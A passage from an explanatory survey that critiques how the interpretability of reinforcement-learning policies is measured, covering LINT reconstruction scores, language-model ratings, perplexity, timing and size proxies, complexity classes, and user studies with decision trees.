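With 23 useless lines in the program, the explanation's action score of 0.73 was no better than a random guess, because a program picked at random from the other 19 synthesised ones also agrees with the original in 73% of states. Much of any match consists of workers collecting resources, so even different strategies share most of their actions. If a random guess counted as 0 and a perfect copy as 1, the three action scores for synthesised programs would be about 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Bashir and colleagues give no such baseline for the human-written programs, so it is hard to say how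 good 0.85 is.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to write a good program for the map without any explanation. The best of five attempts got the same result as the original in 42% of games, half the figure for programs rebuilt from an explanation. The explanation clearly helps, but it may not account for all of the similarity. In the published example, the rebuilt program trains workers above the base and light units to the left, as the original does, though the explanation mentions neither direction. The reconstructor may have guessed them in one of its five attempts, or copied them from an example in the description of the language.

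### What useless code leaves untested

LINT's scores fall as programs get more cluttered, and Bashir and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores track readability. Clutter is a problem in synthesised programs, as the racing car's centre-line test showed. But many policies are hard to read for other reasons, such as weighted sums or features with no clear meaning, and the MicroRTS test includes neither.

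The linear Mountain Car policy with nine numbers could get a perfect score without being easy to understand. An explainer allowed to mention numbers could list all nine and describe how to combine them, and the reconstructor could then rebuild the policy exactly. A reader of that explanation would still not see that the car pushes in the direction it is moving.

On the other hand, LINT can catch explanations that sound right but are wrong. For example, a program rebuilt from ChatGPT-4.1's apparently mistaken summary of the scheduling program would probably choose different jobs, which would lower the score.

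The score also depends on what the reader already knows. Bashir and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner learning from the program, and less about an unusual programming language than an expert in it. This may be one reason the Java programs scored higher than those in the small language, even though the researchers added more useless lines to the Java programs.

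*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses almost the same loop to grade the language model instead of the program. Its scores correlate strongly with models' performance on standard coding tests. A LINT score therefore depends on both the program's readability and the model's skill, so two LINT scores are comparable only if the same model produced both.

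No one seems to have published a repeat of the MicroRTS test with a newer model. The closest evidence comes from work on undoing obfuscation. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics? (2025)* trained three models to restore obfuscated C programs, and GPT-4.1-mini did best. Training with extra information from a program analysis tool improved all three. In *JsDeObsBench (2025)*, which tests models on obfuscated JavaScript, general-purpose models did worse as the code got longer, while models specialised in code were less affected. The same cluttered policy would therefore probably get different scores from different models. A strong enough model might rebuild every version in the table, and LINT would then no longer separate clean programs from cluttered ones.

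### Opinions, predictions and surprise

A simpler method is to have language models rate readability. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) copies networks into a few rules, each with its own linear formula for the action. Six language models rated these rules and an ordinary decision tree from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. On Mountain Car, the rules averaged 4.3 and the tree 2.1. On a simulated cheetah, the tree averaged slightly higher, at 3.0 to the rules' 2.6.

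Two of the questions are about whether the policy has too many regions or too many parameters, and the models often gave small size as a reason for their ratings. On Pendulum, the models compared four short rules with a tree of more than 200 lines. So the ratings largely measure length again. The new rules always appeared first, as "Model A", so any preference for the first option would have helped them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

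A language model can also be used to predict what the policy will do, which is closer to testing simulatability. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two problems with this method for text classifiers. First, the language models mostly solved the task themselves. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples, and explanations usually added little. Second, when the researchers hid the category names, the best "explanation" simply revealed them.

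The first problem could easily arise with policies. A language model asked what a LunarLander policy does when the craft is falling fast might work out that firing the main engine is sensible and answer without using the policy's text. Poché and colleagues recommend testing mainly on the classifier's mistakes. The equivalent for a policy would be states where it does something unexpected.

A third group of measures uses **perplexity**, which is high when a language model gives the next piece of text a low probability. Abdelsalam, Peitek and Maurer (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, found that peaks in perplexity match signs of confusion in programmers' brain activity. But perplexity doesn't seem to work as a score for a whole program. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, compared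 the perplexity of 50 Java methods with how badly people had understood them, and found a correlation of only 0.18, not statistically significant. They also examined 171 changes that code reviewers had requested to make code clearer. The older version had the higher perplexity in 47% of cases, about what chance would give. Results also varied widely between language models, and some correlations were negative.

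Kohler and colleagues wrongly describe LINT as a perplexity measure, but they also object that querying a language model is too slow for experiments with thousands of policies, whereas their own scores can be computed with only a processor and a clock.

### Unfolding a policy into plain Python

For their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies for 16 tasks. The policies were linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and networks with at most two layers of 16 units. Each policy got two scores:

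- **Time per action** stands for the work of tracing one action by hand. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling (2025)* measured this directly by timing 30 people.
- **Size in bytes** stands for the work of reading the whole policy.

These correspond to the two senses of simulatability that Lipton distinguished for trees.

Timing the policies as they normally run gives misleading results. The usual code calls a library:

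```
action = policy.predict(observation)
```

The library may do many multiplications at once, which a person can't, and the fixed overhead of calling it can take longer than the arithmetic. When Kohler and colleagues timed policies this way, policies of the same type got nearly the same score regardless of how many parameters they had.

They therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, writing out each operation to run in sequence. A linear policy becomes a few sums and a comparison, a tree becomes nested ifs, and a network becomes a long list of sums. All policies then run on the same type of processor.

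The complete tree of depth 10 and the 371-parameter Mountain Car network show why the two scores can rank policies differently. The tree is much faster because choosing an action takes only ten comparisons. But written out in full, the tree takes about 3,000 lines and 140,000 characters, while the network takes about 5,000 characters.

Kohler and colleagues found that trees beat networks on time, but that networks could beat trees on size when the two had similar numbers of parameters. They count this result in favour of their method because it agrees both with user studies that favour trees and with Lipton's point about compact networks.

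### What a clock and a byte count miss

A processor compares two numbers about as quickly as it multiplies them, but a person can check whether velocity is above zero much faster than they can multiply −30.83 by 0.0137. Hein and colleagues' complexity measure at least gave harder operations more weight. The byte count is also inflated by indentation, which would make up about three-quarters of the characters in the depth-10 tree.

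Neither score depends on what the inputs mean, so the Seaquest program's puzzling subtractions would score no worse than ones that gave a real distance. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead of bytes, similarly acknowledge that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its tests use clearer attributes.

Loops are also hard to score. The Karel staircase program is short because it uses a "while" loop. Unfolding would replace the loop with one copy of its instructions for every step, so the program's size would depend on the staircase. Kohler and colleagues note that the size of such a policy would change during an episode, and they left policies with loops out of the comparison.

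Size scores also depend on what researchers choose to count. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report a size of 185 for a Mountain Car tree of depth 5 and 24 for their own rules, with nearly the same return. A tree of that depth has at most 31 tests, but their formula for trees adds up the length of every path, so it counts the top test once for each leaf.

### Return against readability

Kohler and colleagues used these scores to compare readability and return across types of policy, and no type was best on every task. On LunarLander, a small network gave the best trade-off on both scores, and policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing return. On Pong, a tree gave the best trade-off.

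The LunarLander result shows that a policy can score well without being understandable. With eight inputs and four actions, the largest network in the study has 484 parameters on this task. A reader may work through it faster than through a poor tree with the same return, but would learn little from the arithmetic about how the craft lands.

Only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise, as it sometimes does in other kinds of machine learning. Another possible explanation is that the small networks learned less from their teacher, since the researchers fitted them with standard settings.

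None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. Relatively readable policies could solve Pong, which has 20 inputs, and the two-legged cheetah, which has 17. The trees had at most 128 nodes by Kohler and colleagues' count, so a larger tree might have solved Seaquest, though it would have been harder to read.

To find out which tasks allow readable policies, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the scores from features of each task. The number of inputs mattered most, accounting for 81% of total feature importance for time and 36% for size. For size, the teacher's return and how far it exceeded the level needed to solve the task also mattered, at about 17% each.

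Part of this comes from the number of inputs. A network whose first layer has 16 units needs 32 multiplications in that layer on Mountain Car, which has two inputs, and 2,880 on Seaquest, which has 180, however simple the best strategy is. Each test in an axis-aligned tree uses one input on either task. The percentages are also rough because there are only 16 tasks.

### How hard a policy is to question

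Barceló and colleagues judge models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. For a given question, they call one type of model more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first type. Their full comparison covers four questions about trees, networks and linear models. A linear model compares one weighted sum with a threshold. All inputs and outputs are yes or no.

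| Question | Trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the output? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these inputs fix the output? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output? | hard | fast | harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | fast | very hard | very hard |

"Fast" means that computing time grows modestly with the size of the model. The other entries mean that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast in every case.

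Suppose a linear model brakes if 3a + 2b + c is at least 4, and that a, b and c are all 1, so the sum is 6. A computer can find the smallest change that stops the braking by trying the input with the largest weight first. Setting a to 0 lowers the sum to 3, so one change is enough. It can find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees braking just as easily. The two largest weights add up to 5, so a and b are enough whatever c is, while a alone gives only 3. Sorting the weights works for any linear model.

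Counting the inputs that produce a "yes" is easier for a decision tree than for a linear model or a neural network. If the path to a leaf tests three of ten binary features, the other seven can take any value, so 2^7 = 128 inputs reach that leaf. Adding these numbers for all the "yes" leaves gives the total. A linear model has no such list of separate cases, but a computer can still approximate the count quickly, which isn't possible in general for neural networks.

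Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that whether a tree or a linear model is more interpretable depends on the question being asked. They also prove, under further technical assumptions, that finding the smallest change is easier for networks with six layers than for networks with 36. But their measure ranks types of model rather than individual policies, so the three-node Mountain Car tree and VIPER's 9,757-node cheetah tree get the same rating.

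Kohler and colleagues measured how hard individual networks are to verify. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state within certain limits leads to an action within certain limits. A useful question of this kind would be whether a lander close to the ground ever pushes itself downwards. They recorded how long a verifier took when the answer was no, because that answer proves the action never happens in those states.

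Verification time rose roughly exponentially as the networks got slower and larger. Kohler and colleagues present this as support for their two scores, but the support is weak because a network with more parameters takes longer to run, fills more bytes and is usually harder to verify. They left out trees because verifying them requires different software, whose running times would not be comparable. The experiment therefore does not test whether the scores rank trees correctly relative to networks.

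## What people can do with a readable policy

Computed interpretability scores are only a proxy for how well people can use a policy. A person may read a policy to predict its next action, to find a fault in it, to work alongside the agent, or to decide how far to trust it. Doing well at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee doing well at the others, and experiments with human participants have mostly measured prediction and trust.

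### Tracing a policy by hand

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies in an online questionnaire: a hardened tree, a decision list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action), and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was.

Participants rated the tree and the list clearly above the network, and finished faster with both. The statistic for the times was 26, close to the 30 it would have reached if every participant's times had ranked the three policies in the same order, so the rankings differed little between participants.

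The network was much easier to trace than a real one because Silva and colleagues had reduced its weights to binary values and left out the activation functions, which replace negative results with zero in the Mountain Car network. Without these functions, the layers amount to one weighted sum per action. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

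The experiment therefore probably understates how tedious a network is to trace. But nobody has to trace one by hand, because a computer can calculate the network's action at once. A person who wanted to understand the network would use a post hoc explanation, which the participants didn't get. Silva and colleagues also based their conclusions on ratings and times, not on how many predictions were right, and someone who misreads a test near the top of a tree can finish as quickly as someone who reads it correctly.

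### Complete and contrastive trees

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) measured accuracy to find out whether readers follow a policy more easily when the tree describes only how that policy differs from one they already know.

Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a 20 × 20 maze. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if the way is blocked. They then read trees describing another player, Bob. Every leaf of a complete tree is an action, while some leaves of a contrastive tree mean that Bob does the same as Alice.

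Suppose that, according to a contrastive tree, Bob moves left if his horizontal position is above 12 and otherwise does the same as Alice. If Bob is at horizontal position 5 and vertical position 14, the reader has to recall Alice's rule, conclude that Bob goes down, and check that the square below is free. The tree contrasts Bob's policy with another whole policy, whereas a question such as "why not right?" contrasts his action with a single alternative.

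Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, and large ones had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination of sizes with each type of tree. "Faster" and "rated easier" refer only to statistically significant differences.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
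| small | small | 86% | 80% | – | complete |
| large | small | 84% | 92% | – | – |
| small | large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| large | large | 90% | 80% | complete | – |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and the contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure, even when they had half as many leaves. Forgetting Alice's rule can't be the main reason for this, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly halfway through. The researchers suggest that keeping the rule in mind while reading the tree may take extra effort.

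The task suited complete trees because participants had to say what Bob does, which a complete tree shows directly. Contrastive trees might have done better if the question had been where Bob and Alice differ. Narayanan and colleagues cite an experiment by Amitai and Amir in which people compared two trained agents, and an explanation contrasting the agents helped them pick the better one more than two complete summaries did.

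Even with a complete tree of at most ten leaves, participants got about one answer in seven wrong, although the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. They were also the more capable readers, because the researchers had excluded 36 of the 87 people recruited online for failing to answer the practice questions correctly within two tries. Some of those excluded may have been careless rather than confused, but it is hard to argue from these results that everyone can read a small tree.

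In the first round, the researchers also asked participants to describe Bob's strategy in a sentence or two. They later dropped the question because it seemed ill-defined even to people who predicted his moves well. Bob may have had no strategy to describe, since his policies came from randomly generated rules rather than training. Still, the participants' difficulty shows that a person can follow a tree to the right action without being able to summarise the policy.

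### Four questions about Ms. Pac-Man

Two related studies measured how well people understood decision trees copied from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, and how much they trusted them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) had 50. In both studies, participants saw a tree and its input values in four game states, and worked out which action the tree would choose in each. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5.

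The inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen, and they have no names. One question gives these values:

```
feature 12 = 6,892.5    feature 4 = 765.0    feature 2 = 6,187.5
```

The tree in the SILVER study checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three conditions hold, so the tree chooses action 7. A participant can work this out without knowing what the features measure, what action 7 does, or whether a ghost is nearby. A correct answer shows that the participant can compare numbers, which is a very limited kind of comprehension.

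A language model's explanation doesn't help much either. Qian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain a similar decision in plain words. The explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have lost their meaning.

It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants read. That question comes from *ReShap*, but its values fit the tree in the earlier study. The new tree first tests feature 13, for which none of the four questions gives a value, and the features in the new worked examples for Ms. Pac-Man are all below 20, not in the thousands. The questions seem to have come from the earlier study. The printed tree also has a depth of only 3, while Qian and colleagues measured return and fidelity on the full tree. Even perfect understanding of the printed tree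 wouldn't show that people can follow the policy that earned the return.

In a second task in both studies, participants watch pairs of game recordings, one played by the network and one by a readable policy, and rate their trust in each. But the only trust measure that either study defines is the rating of the tree. Without a rating for the network, readers cannot tell whether the tree affected trust. *ReShap* presents its results in charts and concludes that the method preserves "human comprehension and trust", a claim that requires comparing trust in the tree with trust in the network.

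### Working with a robot in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming (2022)* tested whether explanations help people who work with an agent. Participants played the building game Minecraft with a simulated robot as their teammate.

The first study measured situational awareness, which includes understanding what a teammate is doing and anticipating what it will do next. Participants who could see the robot's decision tree did better on both (p < 0.001 for understanding and p < 0.05 for anticipating).

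The second study measured how well the team performed. Beginners did better when the robot came with a simpler status display, but not when it came with the decision tree. The researchers attribute this to the greater mental effort of reading a tree. For experienced players, they suggest that paying attention to explanations hurt performance more than understanding the robot more accurately helped it. A player who stops to read a tree loses building time, and an expert may already have a good idea of what the robot will do.

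Yet both beginners and experts rated the robot with a tree as more trustworthy, more intelligent and a better teammate than a robot without explanations. Beginners trusted it more even though the tree didn't help them perform better, which is a good reason not to treat a high trust rating, like the one in *ReShap*, as evidence that a policy is useful to people.

### Who has looked for faults?

Participants in these experiments were not asked to find faults, although this may be the most important use of a readable policy. In the known examples, such as the tree that followed walls in a grid puzzle and the Pong player that relied on its opponent, researchers found the faults by reading policies that their own methods had produced. They knew the task well and had plenty of time.

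The closest experiment with other people is the small editing test with LEAPS programs, so it is still unknown how often an engineer would notice a fault in an unfamiliar tree.

### Where the claim about trees comes from

Researchers often write that user studies have shown trees to be more interpretable than other models. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues write that user studies established the belief that trees are more interpretable than linear formulas, oblique trees and neural networks. They cite four works from 2010 to 2014, all older than VIPER. One is a position paper by Alex Freitas about classification models, which Narayanan and colleagues also cite for the claim that people can easily understand small trees.

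If these studies are weak evidence about policies, they also give only weak support to the computed scores that agree with them. The SILVER study and *ReShap* credit their comprehension task to the 2025 comparison, which was designed to do without human participants. That comparison measured running times and file sizes instead, and it cites a position paper on classifiers.

The belief may well be true. Silva and colleagues' results support it for hand tracing, and the Minecraft study found that trees helped people anticipate a robot. But Kohler and colleagues themselves note that, according to surveys of the field, every such belief should be tested with users. They also note that a result holds only for a particular set of users, application and definition of interpretability.

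### Why evidence about classifiers is not enough

A policy makes a decision at every step, and each action affects what the agent observes next. So a reader who wrongly expects the car in the valley to push left will also be wrong about where it goes. A classifier such as the seven-rule list for stroke risk gives one answer per patient, and misreading one patient's score doesn't change the next patient's data.

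A reader's errors add up over an episode, as a surrogate's do. If a reader predicted each action with the 86% accuracy that Narayanan and colleagues found for complete trees, and the errors were independent, the reader would get ten actions in a row right about 22% of the time.

Long episodes also have patterns that a reader can't see in any single decision. The parking controller gets out of its space by moving forward and backward several times, and a reader could predict each move without realising that the car gets further out each round.

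But feedback can also make a policy easier to understand than a classifier. A person who works with an agent sees many of its actions and their results, and can correct a wrong expectation without reading anything. The experiments with cart-pole, the maze and Ms. Pac-Man used questions about separate states, so they largely treated policies as classifiers. They didn't measure the extra difficulty or the help from feedback.

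### What a fair test would require

A fair test would compare a readable policy with a neural policy that comes with a good post hoc explanation. That explanation could be a policy summary, which shows a selection of states and the actions the agent takes there. Narayanan and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations of this kind helped people choose between agents or anticipate their actions. The explanation could also be the display of likely futures that Gozlan and Goldman designed for traffic lights.

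Researchers would choose a task on which both policies earn about the same return, such as the continuous version of Mountain Car. They would randomly assign participants to three groups, which would get the readable policy, the network with its explanation, or only recordings of the network. The third group is necessary because people can often guess a sensible action without any explanation. All groups should have equal time and access to a simulator, so that the result doesn't depend on who is better at arithmetic.

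The prediction questions should cover unusual states, and should test whether people can predict where the agent will be some steps later as well as its next action. If the readable policy is only a surrogate for the network, the correct answer has to be the network's action. In *ReShap*, the correct answer was the tree's action, although one of its LunarLander trees agreed with the network in only 78% of states.

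To test whether people can find faults, researchers could plant a fault in half of the policies and count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose people who read a decision tree flag 80% of the faulty policies but also 60% of the sound ones, so they judge 60% of all policies correctly. If people given a post hoc explanation flag 60% of the faulty policies and 10% of the sound ones, they judge 75% correctly, although they find fewer faults. Which group did better depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

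A test of trust would need both reliable and unreliable agents. If people trust a lander that often crashes as much as one that lands safely, the readable policy has made them more confident without helping them tell which agent is reliable. A test of teamwork would need to count the time people spend reading and report results for beginners and experts separately, since the Minecraft study suggests the same explanation can affect them differently.
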